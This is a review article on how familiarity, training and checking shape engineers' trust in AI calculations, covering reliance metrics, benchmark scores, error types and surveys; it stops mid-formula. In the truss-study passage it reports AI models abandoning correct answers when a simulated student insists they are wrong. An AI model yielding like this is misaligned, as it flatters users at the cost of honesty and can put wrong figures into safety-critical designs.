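# How familiarity, training and experience of checking shape engineers' trust in AI calculations

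## What it means to trust a calculation, and how trust is measured

Engineers and engineering students now ask AI tools calculation questions. These tools include chatbots built on large language models, which generate answers piece by piece from patterns in their training text. Some of the answers are used to judge whether a floor will hold or a flight can leave. Researchers who study trust in AI calculations examine when people accept such answers, when they reject them, and how often they choose correctly.

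A structural engineer needs the greatest bending moment in a floor beam, which is the strongest turning effect the loads produce anywhere along it. The beam spans 6 metres, rests freely on a support at each end and carries 10 kilonewtons on every metre of its length. An AI tool returns 30 kilonewton-metres. She can use the number in the design, check it, or discard it and do the calculation herself. The correct value is 45, which is the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight. Dividing by twelve instead gives 30, the correct moment at the ends of a beam built rigidly into its supports. The wrong answer does not look absurd, but a beam sized for it would have two-thirds of the strength it needs, before any safety factor. Such a calculation is safety-critical, meaning that an uncaught error could injure or kill someone.

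### Trust as a belief, reliance as an act

The terms for describing her decision come mostly from research on autopilots and process controllers. Lee and See (2004) brought that research together in *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. In their model, what people have seen and heard of a machine shapes their beliefs about it. Those beliefs shape their trust, which shapes what they intend to do, and they act on their intentions if time, workload and effort allow.

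The goal of a calculation is a correct number, so trust can be defined more narrowly here as a person's belief that a tool will give a correct result when an error would matter. (Lee and See separate beliefs from attitude, but this definition combines them, as questionnaires often do.) *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a guide to the field's methods, treats uncertainty and risk as preconditions for trust, with certainty and control taking its place where either is missing. Once the engineer has worked out 45 herself, she doesn't need to trust the tool about this beam.

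Reliance means using the tool's result in the work, whatever the person says about trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. An engineer may use a bending moment the tool calculated, even though she doubts it, because the drawings must go out at midnight. Her colleague may think the tool is excellent but never use it because the firm forbids it.

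Construction research had to borrow these ideas from other fields. Emaminejad, North and Akhavian (2022), in *Trust in AI and Implications for the AEC Research*, reviewed 490 articles published between 1985 and 2021 and knew of no earlier study of trust in AI for architecture, engineering and construction. On their keyword map, papers on trust and papers on construction form two clusters with almost no links between them.

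Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Someone who trusts a friend with a secret expects her to keep it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, and feels betrayed if she tells. Software has no goodwill, and nobody can hold it responsible. People can still have confidence in software, believe it is competent and be harmed if it fails, but Ryan classes that as a form of reliance. He would therefore not call the belief defined above "trust". Researchers can measure the belief under either name, so the dispute does not affect their results. Ryan's practical worry, that talk of trusting a machine shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it, is harder to dismiss.

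### When trust fits the tool

Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. For calculations, calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's accuracy on the task at hand. This is difficult mainly because accuracy can vary from one task to another. Suppose a tool handles single-span beams well but often fails on beams that run over several supports. An engineer who trusts it equally on both will distrust it on the single-span beams and overtrust it on the others.

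Lee and See call what she lacks functional specificity, meaning trust in particular functions of a system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Built Environment Decision-Making* (Behzadan, 2024) gives an example from bridge monitoring. When the readings of a deck-vibration sensor begin to drift, an engineer with high functional specificity adjusts her trust in the system, while one with low specificity may reconsider only after the whole system fails. Behzadan uses a separate word, trustworthiness, for qualities of the system itself, such as its reliability, so a tool can be trustworthy even if no one trusts it.

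Overreliance is accepting wrong results from the tool, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Lee and See use the older and somewhat broader terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

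Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It often leads to overreliance, but an engineer who copies a correct 45 from the screen without checking the loading shows the bias and still gets the right number. Another engineer may check the 30 carefully, make the same mistake about the supports, and accept a wrong number without automation bias. Lawyers use the term more loosely. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects people who oversee AI systems to stay aware of automation bias, and Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the term there means overtrust in AI outputs.

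### Four influences that travel together

Four things could lead the engineer to use the number or to check it. Familiarity is how much a person has used AI tools. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the engineering itself, such as statics, design codes or meteorology. Verification is testing a result by a method that does not depend on the tool that produced it, so asking the same chatbot the same question again does not count. Training can affect any of the four, depending on what it teaches.

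A person can use AI regularly, understand how it works, know statics, or have the means to check a result, without having any of the other three. A site manager has used a chatbot every day for two years to draft emails and material lists, but he has never read about how it works or studied statics, and he has no means of checking a bending moment. A statistician can explain why a language model may give two different answers to the same question, but she hardly ever uses one and doesn't know what a bending moment is. A retired bridge engineer with forty years of experience in statics has never used a chatbot. When a caller asks him whether a moment of 30 is right but hangs up before giving the span or loading, he can't check it. A technician who knows neither AI nor statics follows the office's checking procedure, enters the span, load and supports into an approved beam program, gets 45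 instead of 30, and stops the drawing.

The technician is the least typical of them, because checking usually takes domain knowledge. The engineer can imagine a cut through the middle of her beam. The support on one side pushes up with 30 kilonewtons, 3 metres from the cut, which gives a moment of 90 kilonewton-metres. The load on that half is also 30 kilonewtons and acts 1.5 metres from the cut, which subtracts 45 and leaves 45. This takes a minute for someone who has learned statics.

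In real groups of people, these influences often occur together. Lee and See report that pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Familiarity may explain that, but pilots also know more about flying, and Lee and See classify the result under culture, here the long shared experience of an occupation.

They also give a reason to expect the influences to work differently. People base their trust on a machine's performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). AI literacy concerns process and purpose. Frequent use supplies evidence of performance only if the user finds out which answers were right, which takes domain knowledge or verification. The site manager's two years provide no such evidence about beams.

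### Ratings, reports and observed choices

Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats trust as something they have to infer, and sorts their methods into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. In studies of engineers, it helps to separate self-reports of how far someone trusts a tool from self-reports of what she does with its answers.

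Rating scales measure the feeling of trust. Participants mark how strongly they agree with statements about a system's reliability, and the researchers average the marks. The method is inexpensive, and it can show that one group feels more confident than another or that a course shifted opinion. But it reduces trust, which varies by task and over time, to one number, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that newcomers to the field too often write their own questions without validating them. A more serious limit is that a rating alone doesn't show whether the trust is justified. An average of 4 out of 5 is overtrust if the tool fails half the time and may be distrust if it fails once in a thousand times. Researchers can use ratings to assess calibration only if they know the tool's accuracy, and preferably vary it.

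*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports an aviation experiment in which four groups made decisions about weather hazards with different levels of support from the tool, then completed a 12-item trust scale. The mean score was 4.02 in the baseline group, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. Both higher scores differed significantly from the baseline, but trust was almost the same with moderate and high support, even though the tool was more accurate with high support. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability correspond to small differences in trust. The scores alone do not show whether the participants missed the difference in accuracy or the questions failed to detect it.

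Self-reported behaviour comes from questions such as "How often do you check an AI result before you use it?" These questions are about reliance, so they are somewhat closer to what engineers do with a result, and a survey can cover months of ordinary work that no experimenter could watch. The answers depend on memory and on what each respondent counts as a check, which could be an independent hand calculation or a second look at the screen. People in a safety-conscious profession also know which answer sounds responsible, and may give it. A survey cannot measure overreliance, because engineers cannot report wrong results they accepted without noticing.

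To measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers have to give them answers already known to be right or wrong and record which ones they accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn against two common measures: the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and the share in which they switch to its answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. Campagner et al. (2026) used 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians from four medical studies, and report agreement as high as 81% alongside differences in how appropriately the clinicians relied on the AI.

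### Three engineers and a hundred answers

Suppose three engineers each receive the same 100 AI answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Engineer A accepts all 100. Engineer B accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Engineer C accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| Engineer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points |
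| B | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 75 points |
| C | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 points |

C is more cautious than A but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and tossing a coin for each answer would do as well on average. C's caution cuts the number of wrong answers that reach the design from 20 to 10, but C also rejects 40 right ones. Of the 50 answers C accepts, one in five is wrong, the same proportion as in A's hundred, compared with one in twenty of those B accepts. The plain agreement rate doesn't show these differences. B agrees with the AI 80% of the time, but so would a fourth engineer who accepted 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. That engineer would be accepting right and wrong answers at the same rate, which gives a difference of zero.

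Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of a tool's errors were random and undetectable, the best policy would be to accept every answer if the tool were more accurate than its user, and to reject every answer if it were less accurate. That reasoning fits judging a skin lesion from a photograph, where a second look may add little. But an engineer can recalculate a bending moment by a different method, which catches random errors as readily as systematic ones.

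Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, puts separate numbers on discernment and caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take AI advice. For advice, the hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice a person follows and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice. Then

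$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FAR})\,]$$

where *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a positive *c* means a general leaning towards rejection. Engineer B has a *d′* of about 2.5 and a *c* of about −0.4, so B discriminates well and leans towards acceptance. C scores zero on both. A's rates of 100% have no finite *z*, which makes the plain difference in percentage points easier to use here.

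Real people behave more like C than B. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's own judgement, people followed correct advice in 34% of cases and wrong advice in 20%, a difference of 14 points. They mostly kept to their own judgement, so they rejected most of the correct advice as well as most of the wrong advice. These rates cover only disagreements, so they are not strictly comparable with the table, and none of the datasets involved an engineering calculation.

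The same authors give a formula for what such habits do to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It assumes that the person and the AI err independently, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. If the person alone is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, the final answer is right with probability

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\mathrm{FAR}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\mathrm{HR}$$

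The terms cover three cases: both the person and the tool are right, a correct person refuses wrong advice, and a mistaken person takes correct advice. Consider an engineer who is right 90% of the time and uses a tool that is right 80% of the time. If she takes correct advice 34% of the time when she is mistaken, and wrong advice 20% of the time when she is right, her final answers are right about 89% of the time, so she would have done slightly better without the tool. With B's rates of 95% and 20%, they would be right 94% of the time.

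Using the formula requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. If the engineer had already answered 45 and the AI also gives 45, we can't tell from her acceptance whether she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out and compute two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with a correct answer kept it against wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found a two-step or multi-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies.

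They also found that 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and that 7 used a simulated AI, so even this best kind of measurement has mostly not been used with professionals doing their own work. Participants might also accept an answer because they are in a hurry or bored with the experiment, not because they trust it. The two-step procedure has another drawback for calculations, because an engineer who works out the moment by hand before she sees the AI's answer has already done the check that she might have skipped at her desk.

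## How accurate AI tools are at engineering calculations

Caution helps only if the tool is wrong often enough. Suppose Engineer C accepts half of all answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the tool is right 57% of the time, then out of a hundred answers C rejects 28 or 29 right ones and 21 or 22 wrong ones. If the tool is right 97% of the time, C rejects 48 or 49 right answers and only one or two wrong ones. The 57% figure was the best score on a set of structural mechanics problems in September 2025, and the 97% figure was the best on a set of truss problems in 2026.

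### Test scores and how fast they age

*SoM-1K* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools on bars, shafts, beams and frames, and *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested them on trusses. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used exam-style problems written for five branches of engineering, including civil and mechanical, and its results now cover models from 2026. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about Hong Kong's fire safety code.

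| Test | Problems | Models | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 1,065, with diagrams or descriptions of them | 8 | 1.0% (GPT-3.5) to 56.6% (Qwen-plus) |
| Gull and colleagues | 150 types, 15 versions of each, text only | 11 | 80.8% (gpt-oss-20b) to 98.8% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Apostolakis and colleagues | 200, with diagrams | 13 | 64.5% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 97.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
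| Qiu and colleagues, multiple choice | 400 | 12 | 66% (DeepSeek-7B) to 90% (Grok-4) |
| Qiu and colleagues, open answers | 68 rated by professionals | 4, one of them in two modes | about 57 to 65 points out of 100 |

Older test scores are out of date. Apostolakis and colleagues note that GPT-4 once answered only 14% of the statics questions in a set from the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, an early step towards a US engineering licence. An engineer who saw a chatbot get a truss calculation wrong in 2024 and hasn't used one since knows very little about how accurate the tools of 2026 are.

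The 57% and 97% scores come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure improvement. Wan and colleagues included stresses, deflections and some structures that can't be solved by equilibrium alone, and they marked an answer wrong if its reasoning failed. The truss test used only structures that can be solved by equilibrium. But the best models also came close to full marks on the wider range of problems in *EngTrace*. The strongest models in the truss test did about as well on trusses the researchers had invented as on trusses from textbooks, so memorised solutions probably don't explain much of their accuracy.

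Good experience with one model is weak evidence that another will be accurate. Among models released in July 2026, truss scores ran from 64.5% to 95.5%, and OpenAI's four models covered the whole range in the table. One engineer's OpenAI model may therefore fail on 3% of these problems while another's fails on more than a third. Newer models don't always score higher either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0%, below the earlier Claude Opus 5 at 91.5%, although the two ran at different effort settings.

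One correct answer is weak evidence that a model's next answer will be correct, because the same model may solve a problem with one set of numbers and miss it with another. Gull and colleagues tested models on 15 versions of each problem type, each with different values. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved all 15 versions for 90% of the types and gpt-oss-20b did so for 31%, but no model failed all 15 versions of more than five types.

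AI tools appear less accurate on design codes than on mechanics. Grok-4 scored 90% on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt named Hong Kong, and 83.75% when it didn't. Scores on the open questions were lower, but they aren't percentages of correct answers. An answer with a small inaccuracy earned 90 points, one that left out critical information 60, one with invented content 30, and one that misunderstood the regulation none. Registered architects and fire engineers rated the answers, and they disagreed so much on 32 of the 100 open questions that Qiu and colleagues dropped those questions. The rated models, which included GPT-4.1, were also older than the models that did best on trusses, which may explain some of the gap between codes and mechanics.

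A pass mark set for people is a poor way to judge any of these scores. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests a model against the 80% pass mark for US reactor operators. People who pass work with colleagues and procedures that can catch their mistakes. If a tool's numbers go into a design unchecked, 80% accuracy means that one number in five is wrong.

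### Where a calculation goes wrong

AI tools can first go wrong when they read the drawing. Wan and colleagues examined 100 problems that no model had solved. Misreading the problem caused 34% of Qwen-VL's failures when it worked from the image of the diagram, and 6% when it worked from a written description. Six of the models in the 2026 truss test solved over 90% of problems that came with diagrams, so the best ones now read textbook sketches well. Models still struggle with large working drawings. In a sample of errors from *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test on such drawings, 47.3% came from failing to reconstruct how the parts relate to each other and 12.1% came from misreading a local detail. Showing models the drawing in better detail, for instance with overlapping crops alongside the whole sheet, raised overall accuracy.

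The next type of error is in the boundary conditions, which describe how the supports hold a structure. The figure of 30 kilonewton-metres for the floor beam is wrong because it applies to rigid supports, which the beam does not have. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the load, the span and the division are all correct.

A wrong assumption can likewise carry through a page of sound algebra. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, trace an example in a fluid mechanics problem. The model makes a bad assumption, so it uses the wrong equation and puts the wrong coefficients into an integral. It then integrates correctly but gets a wrong answer. A reader who checks that each line follows from the one before will find no fault after the first few lines.

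In a test of 696 diagram problems, neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor the small Qwen3-VL-8B averaged more than 4 out of 10 in any subject. Newer models have overtaken both, and the scoring is severe because it multiplies the marks for each later step by the marks for the steps it depends on. A language model that graded Gemini's solutions in a single reading gave them 8.0. Part of that gap comes from leaving out the multiplication, but it is still a warning that flawed solutions can look good.

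The model may also use the wrong formula. Bekele (2026), in *GeoMCP*, a paper on a tool for soil and foundation calculations, gives the example of an engineer who asks for the bearing capacity of a foundation by Meyerhof's method. The model may write code that takes one factor from a different method:

$$N_\gamma = 2(N_q+1)\tan\phi' \quad\text{in place of}\quad N_\gamma = (N_q-1)\tan(1.4\,\phi')$$

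Here *φ′* is the soil's friction angle and *N<sub>q</sub>* is another factor that depends on *φ′*. At 32 degrees the first expression gives about 30 and Meyerhof's gives about 22. The part of the bearing capacity from the weight of the soil under the foundation would be more than a third too high, and the code would run without an error message.

Models can make similar mistakes with code clauses, quoting one from an earlier edition or another country, or making one up. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* warns of equations that do not exist and tells engineers to keep the code on hand and look up each equation in it. It also states that language models cannot reliably perform calculations, a claim that has dated more than its advice about clauses. It supports the claim with a list of weaknesses that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, generated in June 2025 and the Institution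 verified.

Arithmetic slips are the easiest errors to understand. One model in the 2025 test set up the right expression for a minimum diameter, the cube root of 16,000/(30π), but evaluated it as 2.123 centimetres instead of 5.54. The part's strength grows with the cube of its diameter, so it would have had about 6% of the strength it needed.

Calculation errors still account for most of the wrong answers in *EngTrace*. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and found calculation errors more often than wrong setups or formulas, especially on easy problems. Newer models make fewer calculation errors when they reason, which means generating intermediate working before they answer. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 11.8 points. Offering a model a Python interpreter for the arithmetic made less difference. Claude Sonnet 5 used it on two-thirds of the problems, and its score changed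 by less than 5 points, though it was already high.

Running code helped an older model much more. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 repeatedly on eight beam problems. The model's results were unreliable when it worked through the problems itself, and significantly better when it wrote code for a computer to run.

A correct answer can also have errors in its working. Gull and colleagues recomputed the arithmetic that models showed when they reached correct answers, and flagged at least one step in 0.6% to 23.2% of those answers, depending on the model. They also inserted 60 misstated rules into the working for correct answers. Their numerical checks caught none of these, and each of the four language models they tested as judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

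Models can find errors in finished work, but they may also reject correct work when a user disputes it. In the truss study, all 13 models found at least 90% of the errors that the researchers had planted in student solutions, although the solutions were neatly typed and contained one error each. When a simulated student insisted that a correct solution was wrong, Gemini 4 Argon agreed on 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 50.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the trusses but maintained that correct work was correct only 78.0% of the time. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask the same question neutrally, so the models might have rejected some of those solutions without any pressure. Still, an engineer who tells a chatbot that its correct answer must be wrong may cause it to change that answer.

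### Three kinds of tool

Most of these errors occur when a language model writes out a calculation. An engineer can follow the derivation from the supports to the result. The derivation may be incomplete, and a second request may produce a different one, but the engineer can recompute every number in it.

A language model can also operate analysis software by turning a request into an input file for a conventional solver, which does the mathematics. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 50 standard jobs of this kind, three times each. With only generic instructions, the models produced a usable description of a structure in 87.0% of runs, but the description matched the intended structure in only 25.0%, and 22.0% of runs passed every check. With the full StructureClaw system, which supplies guidance for each type of structure and validates the input before the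 analysis, 82.9% of runs passed every check. The researchers changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Consistency improved less, with only 67.3% of model-job pairs succeeding all three times.

Errors are now more likely in the input than in the arithmetic. If the model enters rigid supports for the floor beam, even a flawless solver returns a bending moment of 30 kilonewton-metres at the ends, because it is analysing a different beam. Adding up the support reactions would not expose the mistake, because they total 60 kilonewtons either way. The engineer has to open the file and check how it defines the supports.

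*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a framework that checks designs with a solver and an automatic design-code checker, then feeds the results back to the language model. The model cannot influence these checks, which should stop it from declaring a failing design safe. However, they can't show whether the design is for the building the client wanted.

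Some machine-learning models learn from past cases to predict how a structure will respond, rather than calculating it as an engineer would. *Research on intelligent generation of structural demolition suggestions based on multi-model collaboration* (2025) describes SeisGPT, which was trained on seismic data and structural engineering principles and immediately returns predicted displacements and accelerations. Such a model won't misquote a clause, but it also gives no derivation. Bekele notes that these models often predict well when their training data are representative, but that they are of limited use outside those conditions and give no insight into why a value results. A prediction for an unusual building may therefore be less reliable but look just as precise. To check it, the engineer has to know what the training data covered or run a separate analysis.

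### Tracing a result to a published standard

Bekele (2026), in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, a post for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, argues that a trustworthy calculation has to meet conditions that accuracy scores don't measure. The engineer must be able to trace every formula to a specific published source, get exactly the same result when repeating the calculation, and defend the choice of method to other professionals. A language model reconstructs formulas from patterns in its training text. Even when it looks up a source and cites it, it may use a different source or a different version of the formula next time.

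In GeoMCP, Bekele has the AI "orchestrate, not calculate". Each method is stored in a readable file that lists its equations, units, assumptions and sources. The language model chooses the method and supplies the inputs, and a fixed program checks the units and evaluates the equations. For a strip foundation from the European Commission's worked examples for Eurocode 7, the European code for foundations, the system calculated required widths of 1.497, 1.211 and 1.738 metres under three sets of safety factors, compared with published values of 1.50, 1.21 and 1.74 metres.

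This is one worked example, reported by the tool's developer. The paper's evidence that unaided models are unreliable includes an out-of-date 2024 study that found accuracy below 30%, but the argument about traceability doesn't depend on that figure. Even if a model is right 97% of the time, the engineer still has to find the 3% of answers that are wrong, and a named equation and source give her something to check.

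However, traceable calculations can still use wrong inputs. In the worked example, the groundwater depth is 1.5 metres in the text but 2.5 metres in a figure, and only the figure's value reproduces the published result. A fixed program would accept either depth and return the same answer each time it was given that depth. Bekele acknowledges that the language model can still misread soil data or misjudge how the ground drains, and that a polished report full of citations may discourage people from reviewing it. Bekele therefore calls independent checking essential even with GeoMCP.

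## Frequent use and familiarity

Surveys tend to find more trust in AI, or at least more favorable attitudes toward it, among people who use it more. It is harder to establish whether the use produced the trust. Engineers who use an AI tool every day see hundreds of its answers, which might teach them how far to trust it, but none of these surveys measured whether people's trust matched the tool's accuracy.

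### What the surveys found

Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues (2025) surveyed 335 people in March 2025 for *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*. They recruited respondents through universities and their own social networks. Respondents said how familiar they were with AI, how often they used it and how confident they were in it for various tasks. They also chose between AI and a human in several scenarios.

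The paper describes familiarity as the most consistent predictor of trust. In chi-square tests, which check whether two sets of answers vary together more than chance would explain, familiarity was associated with confidence in AI for simple decisions, complex decisions and mathematical problems. The associations were modest, with Cramér's V values of 0.23, 0.14 and 0.19 respectively, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Frequency of use was associated only with confidence in AI for simple decisions (0.21).

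They also fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several influences at once. In it, people one standard deviation higher on familiarity were 0.28 standard deviations higher on trust, and the figure for frequency of use was 0.22. The strongest predictor, at 0.34, was confidence in AI's ability to make complex decisions, which is close to a measure of trust itself. The model explained 43% of the variation in trust, but three of its five predictors were confidence ratings of this sort.

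People may call themselves familiar with AI because they use a chatbot daily or because they have read about how it works, so the familiarity question mixes use with AI literacy. The frequency question measures use more directly, though its examples were voice assistants such as Siri. The paper's results conflict on mathematics, the task closest to an engineering calculation. Its main table links confidence to familiarity, but its chart of test results links confidence to frequency of use.

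Trust was lower where more was at stake. In the survey, 56.7% of respondents trusted a doctor's judgement more than an AI's treatment recommendation. Familiarity didn't significantly predict the answers to that question, so the survey gives little reason to expect frequent users to trust AI more with a safety-critical calculation. A smaller share, 42.1%, trusted a human driver more than a self-driving car. That task was also classed as high-stakes, but the question was about choosing a route to avoid traffic.

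The pattern looks steeper among engineering students. In *Integrating AI-Assisted Learning Analytics for Personalized STEM Instruction*, Sadeghvaziri, Javid and colleagues (2026) asked 185 of them how often they used AI for coursework, and averaged four ratings into an attitude index from 1 to 5.

| Use of AI for coursework | Students | Average attitude index |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 1.88 |
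| Rarely | 49 | 2.88 |
| Sometimes | 89 | 3.31 |
| Often | 28 | 3.52 |
| Very often | 9 | 4.00 |

An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them, gave *F* = 20.95 (*p* < 0.001). Frequency of use accounted for about 32% of the variation in the index, a large effect, and remained a significant predictor when the authors controlled for year of study and course load. However, more than half of the variation between the groups comes from the ten students who never use AI. Across the 166 who use it rarely, sometimes or often, the group averages rise only from 2.88 to 3.52.

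The index is also a poor measure of trust. Its four ratings cover whether AI improves understanding of the course, whether overreliance could weaken critical thinking (reverse-scored), whether AI gives accurate and ethical information, and whether the student supports responsible use. Only the third concerns accuracy, and it combines accuracy with ethics. A student could give the lowest possible rating on that item and still score 4.0, the average of the heaviest users, by giving the most favourable answers to the other three.

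On the accuracy question alone, 15.1% of the students chose 4 or 5, and 43.8% chose 1 or 2. The paper reports how the index varies with use, but not how the accuracy rating does. Frequent users may like AI more as a study aid without being more willing to believe its numbers. Students clearly didn't need much trust in AI to use it, since 76.8% used it for homework help and at least six in ten did so without rating its accuracy above the midpoint.

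In a third questionnaire, trust hardly changed from one year to the next. Filippi, Vaglio and Motyl (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI in Engineering Education*, put the same questions to 58 engineering students at the University of Udine in Italy in 2023–24 and to 48 in 2024–25. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.15 in the first year and 3.23 in the second, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.441). An index of AI literacy rose from 2.90 to 3.30, or 0.42 standard deviations (*p* = 0.031). That index includes frequency of use and familiarity as well as understanding, so the later students seem to have had more experience with AI but hardly any more trust in it.

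This is only weak evidence against the idea that use builds trust. The paper calls its study longitudinal, but it compared two different groups of students and followed nobody over time. Answers to the trust questions were also not very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that researchers usually want above 0.7, was 0.68 in the first year and 0.53 in the second. With groups this small, the results fit anything from a slight fall in trust to a rise of a quarter of a point. Even the rise in AI literacy would not be statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the paper says it adopted. The abstract also reports a significant rise in attitude, which the paper's own results don't support (*p* = 0.243).

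### Whether use comes before trust

People who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Suppose a firm has 50 engineers who trust AI and 50 who are sceptical, and 40 of the trusting engineers and 10 of the sceptics take up a new AI tool. If nobody changed their mind, a survey a year later would show that 80% of users trust AI, compared with 20% of non-users. This selection problem affects every survey that compares heavy and light users at a single time.

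A path model can't settle whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use, because the researchers choose which way the arrows point. Alasmari and colleagues drew theirs from use to trust. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), another survey of students, has the arrow going from trust to routine use and estimates that path at 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.69). Data from one point in time will often fit either direction about equally well. Sadeghvaziri and colleagues concede that their survey can't establish causality, but they claim too much when they write that their analysis isolates engagement as the main driver of attitudes.

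A third factor may cause both frequent use and trust. An engineer who mostly designs single-span beams may use a tool often and trust it because it gets those beams right, while a colleague who designs unusual structures may have good reason to do neither. The correlation would then reflect differences in the tool's accuracy on their work, and both engineers' trust could be well calibrated.

Asking whether people have used AI no longer distinguishes between them. Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) found that 98% of the computing students they surveyed in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had tried it, and describe the students as treating it as a helper rather than an expert. Any selection among such students must operate through how often they use AI and what they use it for.

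A longitudinal study of engineers would have to question the same people several times, starting before they first use the tool. It should measure their use from software logs instead of memory. It should test whether heavy use in one period predicts a rise in trust in the next, allowing for each person's initial trust, and whether trust predicts later use. The researchers would also have to record which model each engineer was using, because trust could rise because the tool improved.

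A randomized study would handle selection more directly. Researchers would randomly assign engineers to use the tool heavily, lightly or not at all for some months, then compare the groups as assigned, including engineers who ignored their instructions. If they grouped engineers by actual use instead, those who already trusted the tool could again end up in the heavy-use group. Either design would also need to end by testing engineers on AI answers known to be right or wrong, to show whether their trust had moved closer to the tool's accuracy.

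In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same 71 students three times during a software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego. The first two surveys came before and after an 80-minute lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes and explains code. About half of the students had never used it before. The third survey followed a ten-day project in which each student used Copilot to add a feature to a large existing program.

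| Students who said their trust had... | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Risen | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fallen | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" averaged 2.96 before the lecture, 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, and neither increase was significant. The average changed little, but individual students' trust moved a lot in both directions, even though they all had the same assignment and tool. Of the students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code.

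There was no comparison group, and the lecture combined use with demonstrations and some teaching about language models, so the project is better evidence of the effect of use alone. Programming also differs from structural design in that the students could run the code and see whether the feature worked.

### Errors that users notice and errors they miss

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 calculations, and an engineer notices 5 of its 20 errors. As far as she can tell, it was right 95 times. In general, if a tool's accuracy is *p* and the user notices a share *q* of its errors, its apparent accuracy is

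$$1 - q(1-p)$$

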